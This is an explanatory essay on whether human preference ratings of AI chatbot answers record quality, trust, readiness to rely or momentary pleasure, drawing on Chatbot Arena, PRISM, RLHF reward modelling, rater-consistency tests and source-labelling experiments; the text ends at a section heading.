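# What human preference ratings of AI outputs measure: trust, reliance or both

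## Preference ratings, trust and reliance defined

A preference rating is a person's recorded judgement of an AI model's output. It can be a choice between two answers, a score on a scale, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The rater may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user in conversation with the model. Researchers and developers use these ratings to rank models. Developers also train models on them so that later versions produce more of what raters favoured.

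Both uses assume something about what the rater was reporting. Besides its quality, a rater may favour an answer because they trust the system behind it, are ready to do what it recommends, or found it pleasant to read. Most people nevertheless interpret a high rating as a judgment of the answer's quality. Engineers and psychologists who study automation developed terms for some of these differences well before chatbots existed, and those terms apply to ratings with only small adjustments.

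### Three forms of rating

The best-known ranking of language models comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote. It had gathered over 240,000 votes when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), and over 3 million a year later, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how voting works. The visitor types a prompt, and the platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can send further messages before choosing A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway it. For HH-RLHF, a dataset that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022, crowdworkers also compared pairs of assistant replies, some for helpfulness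 and some for harmlessness.

Choosing between two answers records which one a rater prefers, but not how good either is or how much better the preferred one is. If a rater thinks two answers deserve 20 and 25 points out of 100, and two others deserve 90 and 95, the recorded choice looks the same for both pairs. Arena's "both are bad" button recovers a little of this information, and a rating scale recovers more. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, uses a scale partly for this reason. It links the survey profiles of 1,500 people from 75 countries to ratings from 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answer the opening prompt, and the participant rates each answer by dragging a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stores the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hides the number so that earlier scores do not anchor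 later ones. Researchers can turn these scores into rankings, but not the reverse. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring takes more thought than choosing, which adds noise, and that the same score may mean different things from different people.

Some interfaces show the rater one answer, which they can mark thumbs-up or thumbs-down or leave unrated. With no other answer on the screen, the rater can compare it only with what they hoped for or expected. Rating is usually voluntary, so the ratings come from people who felt strongly enough about the answer to press a button.

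It also matters who asked the question. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava et al., 2022) distinguishes the first-person judgement of someone who has used a model from the third-party judgement of someone who reads the output afterwards. An annotator who compares two replies to a stranger's question about a rash does not have to act on either reply. Arena visitors and PRISM participants write their own prompts, which brings them closer to a user's position, but those who write a prompt only to test a model may have no more at stake in the answer than the annotator does.

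### From ratings to a trained assistant

Developers use people's choices between answers to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the recipe that was standard around the time ChatGPT appeared. Developers start with a language model trained to predict text and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with suitable responses. They then gather pairs of answers to about 100,000 prompts, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and use the choices to train a reward model (also called a preference model). The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and an answer, and it is trained to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. In the last stage, the assistant answers a further set of prompts,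 the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm shifts the assistant towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. People do not rate these answers, so the assistant learns from human opinion only indirectly, through the patterns the reward model found in the earlier choices. Newer recipes have many more rounds, and some rewards now come from automatic checks of, for example, a mathematical result, but the recipes still include training on preferences.

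### What the score in the Bradley–Terry model stands for

To get from a pile of choices to a number for each answer or model, both leaderboards and reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item a hidden positive strength p and takes the probability that a judge prefers A to B to be p_A / (p_A + p_B). If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, and divides top and bottom by the strength of A, the expression becomes

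P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it, and a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

If model A wins 62 of 100 votes against model B, the odds in its favour are 62 to 38, or 1.63, and r_A - r_B is the natural logarithm of 1.63, about 0.49. Training a reward model on these votes gives the same gap. For each vote, the training procedure applies a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. With a gap of 0.49, the penalty is 0.48 for a vote for A and 0.97 for a vote for B, and no other gap gives a lower average penalty when votes split 62 to 38. If B beats a third model C by the same margin, the gap between A and C is 0.98, so A should beat C about 73% of the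 time, even if nobody has compared them.

None of this arithmetic depends on why a rater chose a response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the score as a stand-in for whatever aspects of the response the rater used to judge it, on the sample of prompts and answers the rater saw. Suppose there are three groups of 100 raters. In the first, 62 people vote for A because they noticed that it was more accurate. In the second, 62 vote for A because it sounded more certain. In the third, 24 people always pick the longer answer, which happens to be A, and the other 76 choose at random, adding 38 votes for A. All three groups produce a gap of 0.49, and nobody can tell them apart from the votes alone.

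Reasons for a preference can also offset each other. If the score is the sum of a part due to accuracy and a part due to tone, a gap of 0.49 might consist of 0.49 for accuracy and nothing for tone, or of 0.80 for accuracy and minus 0.31 because A hedged. More votes of the same sort would narrow the uncertainty around 0.49 but would not show how it divides between accuracy and tone. It would help to have pairs of answers that differ in accuracy but not in tone, and vice versa. The sample of answers also limits what can be learned from the ratings. If every answer in a dataset is correct, accuracy cannot have influenced any choice in it, and a reward model trained on that dataset cannot learn from it that accuracy matters.

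Psychologists discuss this problem under the name of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. They distinguish the construct, which is what one wants to know about, from the indicator, which is what one records. For a preference rating, the indicator is a button press or a slider position, while the construct is open to argument. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list three assumptions about the construct behind RLHF: that each person has a preference concerning the response, that the rating task captures this preference, and that combining raters recovers the true signal when they disagree. Their example of a failure is the word "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable, though all of them press the same button. Such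 an annotator can be consistent from week to week and still rate something other than what the developer had in mind, so a test for unstable ratings would not catch the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues find it plausible that ratings do measure what developers suppose when one answer is clearly better and everyone understands the criterion in the same way.

### Trust and distrust

Research on automation relies most on the definition of trust in Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which describes trust as an attitude. It is the expectation that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. According to Lee and See, beliefs about a system, such as that it got the last three dates right, shape a person's attitude towards it. That attitude inclines the person to form an intention, which becomes behaviour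 if circumstances allow.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, reconciles the two definitions by treating this willingness as the result of weighing the attitude against perceived risk. The distinction matters when interpreting a rating, because a user can have the same favourable expectation of a chatbot when asking about a pub quiz and when asking about a dose of medicine, but be willing to act on the answer only for the quiz.

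The definition includes uncertainty and vulnerability, and Lee and See add that trust comes into play only when a person depends on the system for a goal of their own. Taken strictly, this means that much preference data does not record trust. The annotator comparing replies about a stranger's rash depends on neither reply. The annotator may well have an opinion about which one deserves trust, but it concerns someone else's situation. Ratings also apply to a single output, while Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that trust may concern a single recommendation, a kind of task, a particular system or AI in general. They also warn against confusing trust with trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. People often trust untrustworthy systems, and some people will not trust even the best one.

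The word "distrust" has two uses. Lee and See use it for trust that falls short of what the system can do. Visser and colleagues, drawing on organisational psychology, use it for a separate expectation that the system will fail, mislead or do harm. The second usage is more useful for ratings. On that usage, a person who has never tried a chatbot has little trust in it but no distrust, and would come to distrust it after catching it inventing a court case. Trust and distrust can also coexist. A programmer may expect a model to write working code quickly but occasionally introduce a security flaw, so she uses it every day and reads every line. Visser and colleagues concede that the empirical case for two separate dimensions is thin and that much of the literature is untested common sense. The distinction still matters for interpreting rating data, because a thumbs-down may come from a person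 who found the answer useless or from one who found it dangerous, and the button records both the same way.

### Reliance

Reliance is a behaviour. A person relies on an output when they act on it, for example by adopting an answer, sending a drafted email or taking a recommended turning. Lee and See say that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. They note that a person who trusts a system may still not use it because there is no time to engage it or the effort outweighs the benefit.

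Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. A cook may fully trust a chatbot to convert cups into grams but do the sum in her head because her hands are covered in flour. A traveller with a fever in a pharmacy abroad may use a translation app that embarrassed him twice the day before, because he has no other way to explain himself. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this "reliance without trust" and takes it as evidence that the two are separate, though closely connected. If both people rated the software, the cook would probably give the higher score, even though she did not use it.

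Whether reliance is good depends on the output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice when making decisions. They describe appropriate reliance as following the advice when it is correct and setting it aside when it is not. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Lee and See give examples of each from automation that predates chatbots. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the equipment's potential benefit. Raees and Papangelis found no agreed way to quantify appropriate reliance, since the competing formulas differ over, among other things, how to count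 people who already had the right answer before seeing the advice.

Appropriate reliance requires more than well-calibrated trust. Suppose a user knows precisely that a system is right four times out of five. Her trust matches its capability, but if she follows every answer, she will still go wrong one time in five, because knowing the system's overall accuracy doesn't tell her which answers are wrong. Raees and Papangelis similarly describe trust as a broad impression of a system, while reliance involves discriminating case by case. People can rate an answer without acting on it, though they may be tempted to treat ratings as a sign of reliance partly because rating a single answer looks more like case-by-case judgement.

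Raees and Papangelis distinguish two ways researchers have measured trust. Perceived trust is what people report, for instance on a questionnaire about the system. Demonstrated trust is what their behaviour shows, for instance when a doctor changes a diagnosis after seeing the system's recommendation. Demonstrated trust is close to reliance, and behaviour can suggest trust where there is none. In the pharmacy example, an observer who saw the traveller hold up his phone would infer trust he did not have. Like perceived trust, preference ratings come from what people report. They are weaker evidence of perceived trust than a questionnaire about trust, however, because Arena voters are asked which answer is better and decide for themselves what "better" means.

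### Four readings of a high rating

A tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit, reads the answer and presses thumbs up. She may have compared the answer with what she knows of the law and found it sound, in which case the rating is a judgement of quality. She may have come to expect that this system will help her with legal questions, in which case the rating is a sign of trust. She may be about to copy the last paragraph into a letter, in which case the rating shows she is ready to rely on the answer. Or the answer may have cheered her up by taking her side after a miserable week, in which case the rating reflects her pleasure in the moment.

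Lee and colleagues' 2022 framework separates quality from preference. Quality covers measures such as accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, while preference covers attitudes such as enjoyment and satisfaction. (This "preference" is narrower than the preference in a preference rating, which can reflect either.) Their example is readers who dislike a certain kind of story but grant that it is good of its kind. Some direct evidence that ratings reflect quality comes from Chiang and colleagues, who reported that crowd votes on Arena agreed well with those of expert raters. This agreement makes it unlikely that the votes are mostly noise, but it doesn't establish that they measure quality rather than enjoyment, since experts may enjoy a confident, well-laid-out answer as much as anyone.

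PRISM asked raters for their reasons. After each conversation, participants scored how well their favourite model had performed on attributes such as good writing, and then how much each attribute had mattered to their choice. The two sets of scores correlated strongly with each other for every attribute except safety, but only weakly with what the same people had called important in an earlier survey. Kirk and colleagues suggest that features of the conversations, the models or the task could explain the weak correlation with the survey. Possibly, too, people who like an answer approve of everything about it and then cite everything as their reason. If so, their explanations add little to the rating itself.

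Experiments are more informative. Suppose a researcher writes two versions of an answer that differ in only one respect, shows them to comparable raters, and observes what the raters do. The four readings lead to different predictions, which follow from the definitions and are not findings.

| If a high rating records… | Only accuracy improves | Only expressed confidence rises | Only agreement with the rater rises | Does the rater then act on the output? |
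|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judgement of quality | Rating rises, if the rater can notice the improvement | No change, or a fall if the answer claims more certainty than it has earned | No change | No prediction |
| Trust | Rating rises once the rater has seen how earlier answers turned out | Rating rises, if the rater takes a sure tone for competence | Rating rises, if the rater takes a shared view for competence | Usually, unless time, effort or risk stands in the way |
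| Readiness to rely | Rating rises, if the rater can notice the improvement | Rating rises, most of all where the rater must decide and cannot check | Rating rises, since acting requires no change of mind | Yes |
| Pleasure in the moment | No change | Little change, perhaps a small rise because hedges are tiresome to read | Rating rises | No prediction |

Checking whether ratings rise when an answer agrees with the rater separates quality from everything else, but it cannot separate trust from pleasure, because ratings should rise whether they measure trust or pleasure. Ratings of the same system's next answer could separate those two, since trust is an expectation about the system and should carry over, while pleasure is a response to a single answer. Trust and readiness to rely are the hardest pair to distinguish by ratings alone. One way to distinguish them is to raise the stakes. If the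 same answer bears on a medical decision instead of a quiz, its rating should stay roughly the same if it measures trust and fall if it measures readiness to rely. Otherwise, somebody has to record what raters do after rating.

The tenant may have pressed the button for all four reasons at once, and a dataset of a million ratings almost certainly reflects a mix of these reasons that varies with the task.

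Two complications affect any such experiment. First, raters who cannot check an answer will not respond to its accuracy, even if they are trying to judge quality, and they may reasonably rely on tone as the only clue available. A preference for confident answers therefore counts against the quality reading only on questions where the rater could have judged the accuracy. Second, the features are hard to vary one at a time. If a rater believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, changing the answer from Sydney to Canberra makes it more accurate but also makes it disagree with the rater. To learn which of the two affected the rating, the researcher also needs raters who already knew it was Canberra and raters who had no idea.

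## Checking whether a rating records a stable opinion

Suppose the tenant who pressed thumbs up sees the same answer a week later and presses thumbs down, though she has learned nothing new about her deposit or the chatbot. It is hard to treat either rating as a record of trust, because trust is an expectation and nothing has happened to change what she expects. Neither rating shows whether she will copy the last paragraph into her letter, either. Both could still record how pleased she felt when she gave them, since moods change from week to week.

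Instability also limits how strongly ratings can correlate with other measures. If people rate the same outputs twice and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.5, the ratings can't correlate above about 0.71, the square root of 0.5, even with a perfect measure of trust. A researcher who finds a weak correlation with trust without checking stability can't tell whether raters were judging something else or whether much of the variation was noise.

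### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Survey researchers have long known about this problem. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found low correlations on several issues. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called non-attitudes. A person with a constructed preference does weigh real considerations, but forms the judgement on the spot from whichever ones come to mind, so a different question or a different day can produce a different judgement.

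The form of the question alone can change the result. In 1971 experiments, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. If the same happens with chatbots, a person could vote for answer A on Chatbot Arena but give answer B the higher score on a PRISM slider.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference data contain both non-attitudes and constructed preferences, especially where raters must judge political neutrality, harm or emotional support.

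### The four consistency tests

Each of their proposed tests compares a rater's judgements with other judgements by the same rater.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Over time | Shows the same item again later | A non-attitude |
| Wording | Asks for the same thing in different words | A constructed preference |
| Order | Swaps the positions of the two answers | A rater who settles for the first acceptable answer, or anchors on it |
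| Related items | Asks about several items that involve the same value, such as privacy | No coherent position, or one that is still forming |

When a rater chooses between two answers, the consistency score is the share of repeats on which they pick the same one. Choosing at random would give about 50%. Exact matches are rare on a 100-point slider, so Ghafouri and colleagues count ratings within 15 points of each other as a match. Allowing a margin can raise the score considerably. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), a single rater unknowingly scored some items twice and gave exactly the same score 54.2% of the time, but came within one point 86.1% of the time. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a rater rescored images after six months, and most of her scores stayed the same or moved by one step on the scale. Her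 agreement with herself, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.54, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Researchers can test the effects of delay and order together. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two answers were, then judged the same pair again after a delay, with the order reversed. Their judgements held steady, which counts against both kinds of instability. If they had changed, the researchers could not have told whether the delay or the order was responsible.

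### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Few preference datasets allow any of these tests, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that come close. One is PRISM, and the other comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. They judged users' requests rather than a model's answers, so their scores are not strictly preference ratings, though the task is similar.

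Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning and counted a pair as inconsistent if the same rater's two scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

Both counts include differences that may have been justified. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts and answers. In nearly all the others, the answers differed, and the rater may have liked one better. A wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs gives a rate of 54.9%, but PRISM raters scored up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, so a pool matched on prompts may contain many answers that deserved different scores.

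The 673 PluriHarms observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these pairs Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt more harmful. Raters scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 of 392 cases. That is a sensible response, but those cases still count towards the 240. The other three pairs make the same request in different words, so they give a cleaner estimate. In those pairs, 29% of raters' paired scores were more than 15 points apart, and 16.7% were more than 30 apart.

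One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across all raters, the first wording averaged 79.6 and the second 64.7. The wording shifted scores in a common direction, so recruiting more raters would not remove the difference. Two versions of a question about reverse-engineering an app had almost equal averages, 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Individual scores were erratic, but the errors cancelled out in the averages. An average over many raters can therefore be useful even when a single rater's score is weak evidence of that rater's opinion and even weaker evidence of their trust.

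### The 44 repeated ratings

To test consistency over time more strictly, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. The ratings in these 44 cases differed by an average of 35 points. In the most striking case, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, including the greeting and a correct answer about geocaching that scored 89 and 15. They attributed 14 to constructed preferences, such as the scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the reply seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the other. Four were measurement artefacts. In one of these, a rater gave 47 to a reply that only repeated the user's question, but elsewhere gave the same reply 1. The last case, a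 reply agreeing with a political statement, looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

These proportions do not measure how common non-attitudes are. The sample included only cases where the scores disagreed, and a rater with no opinion can give the same score twice by luck or habit. The sorting also relied on judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues labelled all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and they take this as a sign that the categories are meaningful. But generic content and the lack of any plausible preference were among the signs they looked for when applying that label, so their method partly produced the pattern.

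Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time. After the opening turn, Kirk and colleagues showed PRISM participants two replies from the same model together, and short replies can easily be identical. One of the prompts is "Do you want to change the topic?", from the middle of a conversation about slavery, which one person is unlikely to have typed on two different days. Someone who gives different scores to identical replies on one screen is being inconsistent, but may only be trying to pick a winner because the task seems to call for one. The greeting's two scores could have a similar explanation if it got 10 beside warmer replies and 100 beside worse ones, or if the rater's expectations changed in between.

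### Harm labels that change when raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters from the full group and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50, then did the same with only the more consistent half of the raters. But in their detailed results, using the consistent half changed the verdict for only 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Using the inconsistent half changed it for 11, and the published figure probably comes from adding the two counts, which gives 28 (18.7%).

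Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency across different prompts, and no one rated anything twice. For each rater, they divided the spread of scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the spread they would expect from a random set of prompts scored by the same person, and they counted a high ratio as inconsistency. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous, so a careful rater should spread scores widely within a theme. Someone who gives every privacy prompt 90 looks consistent by this measure but may not be reading closely.

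The consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Choosing raters by consistency clearly changes the verdicts, at least on a set of prompts that Li and colleagues had weighted towards borderline cases. It is much less clear that the new verdicts are closer to what people think.

### Inattention and better noise models

Inattention probably doesn't explain every inconsistent rating. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and that they vary with wording and type of content. Still, a person can pass an attention check and skim a greeting, and the four artefacts look very much like skimming. Whether raters are inattentive or have no opinion matters most for choosing a remedy. Better pay and slower pacing may help inattentive raters, but they won't create an opinion about a greeting such as "Hi there!"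 in someone who has none.

Another objection is that statistical models can already handle noisy raters. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone who picks A over B three times out of four has a weak preference for A, with a score gap of about 1.1, and there is nothing wrong with training on that. The model can also include a separate noise level for each rater. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but reply that a developer can't tell from a noise level why the choices vary, and so can't tell whether to reword the question, drop the item or keep the data. This seems right. They add that inconsistent raters lean towards leniency, which ordinary noise would not cause, but that claim depends on the doubtful measure of spread within themes. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model.

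### Consistent raters who mean different things

A rater can pass all four tests without measuring what the developer wants. Annotators who disagree about what "helpful" means could each repeat their own choices next month, in either order and under a reworded instruction. Their disagreement would go unnoticed because none of the tests compares one rater's idea of "helpful" with another's, or with the developer's. For the same reason, a rater who always rewards whatever is most pleasant to read will look reliable.

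Researchers need other methods to find such differences. In differential item functioning analysis, they match people from different groups who have similar overall scores, then look for items that the groups still respond to differently. They can also interview raters about how they made their decisions. A developer who can't do either can at least replace "helpful" with narrower questions, such as whether the answer is accurate and whether it is complete.

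### Prolific's 66% ceiling

Unstable opinions might also explain why people's choices are hard to predict. *The State of HUMAINE* describes a large study by Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online research. People talk to two anonymous models about whatever matters to them and pick the one they prefer. Prolific tried to predict about 50,000 of these choices from features of the conversations, including length, hedging, flattery and quality scores from another model, and was right about 66% of the time. Having a language model read both conversations and guess which model the person chose changed accuracy by about one percentage point. Features that a model had proposed after seeing people's choices made the predictions slightly worse when those features were scored blind.

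The remaining 34% may be stable opinion that the predictors miss, or people's ratings may vary from one occasion to the next. Prolific does not claim that it is noise, and plans to have the same people make the same comparisons twice, which could help distinguish the two explanations.

Suppose that noise in raters' choices is the only limit on a predictor's accuracy and that every comparison is equally hard. Each rater then picks the favoured answer with probability 0.66, and a predictor that always names that answer is right 66% of the time. A rater who chooses twice picks the favoured answer both times with probability 0.66², or 0.436, and the other answer both times with probability 0.34², or 0.116. She therefore repeats her own choice about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

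Real comparisons vary in difficulty. At the other extreme, 32% of them might be so obvious that raters never waver, while the other 68% are pure coin tosses. The predictor would still be right 66% of the time (all of the 32% and half of the 68%), but raters would now repeat themselves 66% of the time as well. So a repeat rate between 55% and 66% would be compatible with noise alone. A higher rate would mean that raters hold stable opinions the predictors have missed. More generally, if people repeat a fraction R of their choices, a predictor that knew every rater's leanings would have an accuracy between

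R and (1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2.

A repeat rate of 80%, for instance, would put the true ceiling between 80% and 89%, well above what Prolific has reached. The calculation assumes that raters make their second choice afresh. Those who remember their first choice and stick to it will seem more stable than they are.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small repeat test of this kind. Ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without, then repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With 75 comparisons, the overall figure could easily be ten percentage points off in either direction. Raters could also call the answers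 about the same, and switching to that option counted as a change, so a forced choice might have produced a higher rate. The result can't settle the question for HUMAINE, but it suggests that developers should be wary of treating slight preferences as firm ones.

Disagreement between people does not show that any one person's opinion is unstable, since two people with firm and opposite tastes will disagree every time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), pairs of experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons between research reports. The paper treats this as a practical upper limit for prediction, but the limit may be higher. By the formula above, a predictor that always names the more popular report could be right for between 71% and 83% of individual judgements.

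Adding a repeat test to a new ratings project costs little. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, in a later session if possible and otherwise with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to spot someone answering almost at random on a slider, but not to rank raters by how often they repeat a choice. With 15 repeats, a rater whose true rate of repeating a choice is 75% will often score anywhere from 64% to 86%.

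## Separating the output from what the rater expected

A repeat test cannot detect an opinion the rater held before reading the answer. If the tenant believes that chatbots are hopeless at law, she may give the answer about her deposit the same low score this week and next, whatever it contains. Her rating would be stable but would still mostly record distrust. To find out how much of a rating comes from such an expectation, a researcher has to change the expectation and keep the output the same.

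### Comparing hidden and named sources

The simplest way is to show the same outputs to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one group the source, and take the difference between their ratings. In this example with invented numbers, 200 people in each group score two answers on a 100-point slider.

| Answer from | Source hidden | Source named | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known model | 70 | 76 | +6 |
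| A little-known model | 68 | 58 | −10 |

The well-known model leads by 18 points when raters see the names and by 2 when they don't, so the names account for 16 of the 18 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20, each difference in the last column has a margin of error of about 4 points. With only 50 people per group, the margin would be about 8 points, so the +6 difference would be inconclusive.

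Raters who don't see the chatbot's name still have expectations, because they know they are reading a chatbot's answer. Raters' general opinions of chatbots affect the scores in both groups and cancel out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. The difference measures only how much the name raises or lowers the ratings.

A third group could rate the answers with the names swapped. If a name changes the score of any answer by the same amount, the little-known model's answer should score about 74 under the famous name. A very different score would suggest that the name changes how people read the answer, or that they noticed something odd about the pairing.

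The same people can also rate twice. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers gave their impressions of a text's fictitious author, learned that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, and answered the same questions again. This removes differences between people, but it makes the study's purpose fairly obvious, so some readers may change their answers because they think they are supposed to.

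A name effect can be reasonable, since a rater who can't check an answer about tenancy law, for example, has good reason to consider how reliable the source has been. But past reliability is evidence about earlier answers, so a developer should hide the names to find out which of two new answers is better, and probably show them to find out which product people will choose.

### Overselling and underselling the same models

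In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) used a sales page to change what people expected of a model. Each of the 162 participants worked with one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. They first saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of participants, the page described the model they would use. Another third saw a page for a stronger model in the same family (oversold), and the rest saw a page for a weaker one (undersold). Everyone then used their assigned model to recreate a target picture, write a message applying for a sales job and turn sets of letters into funny acronyms.

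Participants rated the model on two scales before and after these tasks. The ratings before use were:

| Group | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurately described | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gaps between the oversold and undersold groups are 0.43 and 0.66 standard deviations. In the description of the procedure, this first survey comes before the landing page, but if so, the page could not have caused the gaps. The description is probably mistaken about the order, since a gap as large as the one for intelligence would arise by chance in only about one in a thousand studies.

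After the tasks, oversold participants had lowered their ratings and undersold participants had raised theirs. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not close, but they don't give the average ratings after use or test whether the remaining gap differs from zero. They show that people revised their ratings more the further the page had been from the truth. This would also happen if everyone ended up with an accurate impression, because those who started furthest away had the most to correct. The evidence that expectations fade with use is therefore stronger than the evidence that they persist.

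Participants produced better work when the model they used was actually stronger. GPT-5 scored each product against a rubric, and the standardised coefficient for the model's true tier was 0.44. The coefficient for the framing was 0.14, which was not distinguishable from zero. On the acronym task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the framing, but the oversold group may have needed more attempts because two-thirds of them were using the weakest model in its family, while two-thirds of the undersold participants were using the strongest.

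Morabito and colleagues then examined what predicted the change in each person's impression. After each task, participants had reported whether the model fell short of, met or exceeded their expectations. A rise of one standard deviation in this measure went with a rise of 0.47 standard deviations in the change on the usefulness scale and 0.50 on the intelligence scale. Growth in people's confidence that they could do the tasks with the chatbot also predicted the change (0.47 and 0.36). Task performance was not a statistically significant predictor on either scale (−0.01 and 0.11).

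This contrast is probably less sharp than it looks, for two reasons. First, expectations, confidence and impressions all come from the same person in the same session, so a good mood could raise all three, whereas performance is scored by an outside judge. Second, the judge's scores were noisy, and noise in a predictor biases its coefficient towards zero. They correlated with the average of three human raters at only 0.30, about as well as the human raters correlated with each other. Performance could therefore matter more than these coefficients suggest, although its effect would have to be much larger to match that of met expectations.

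### Whether public leaderboards have the same problem

Morabito and colleagues' experiment does not test their conclusion that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure expectation management at least as much as they measure the model. Each participant used one model, presented under a name, and rated it on general scales of usefulness and intelligence rather than choosing between two answers, as visitors to Chatbot Arena do. Those visitors see the models' names only after they vote, so a landing page has no obvious way to influence the vote.

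Having raters compare two answers also helps separate the quality of the output from what they expected. If a rater expects chatbots to do well and mentally adds the same amount to both scores, the addition cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between the scores.

The effect of voters' expectations does not cancel out if they recognise a model from its style. Suppose two models are equally good, but a fifth of voters recognise one of them and always vote for it, while the others split evenly. The recognised model wins 60% of the votes, a score gap of about 0.41 that comes only from its reputation. Morabito and colleagues accept that hiding names works only when voters cannot identify the model from its output, and they leave open how often voters can. Until somebody measures that, the claim that reputation affects leaderboard scores is an inference. It is more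 plausible for ratings given inside a named product, such as a thumbs-up in a company's own app.

Arena could ask voters to guess the models before revealing them, but the guesses would be hard to interpret. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians rated psychological advice without knowing who wrote it. They guessed the source at about chance level, yet they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written, so even wrong beliefs about the source can be associated with ratings. The belief may also follow from the rating. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit unlabelled pictures they like to human artists, but the study could not establish whether liking led to the belief or the reverse. Similarly, a voter may guess that an answer came from a famous model because they already liked it.

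When a study can't hide the source of an output, Morabito and colleagues suggest asking raters a few questions about their expectations alongside the rating, so that analysts can adjust for those expectations.

### Lower ratings for text labelled as AI-written

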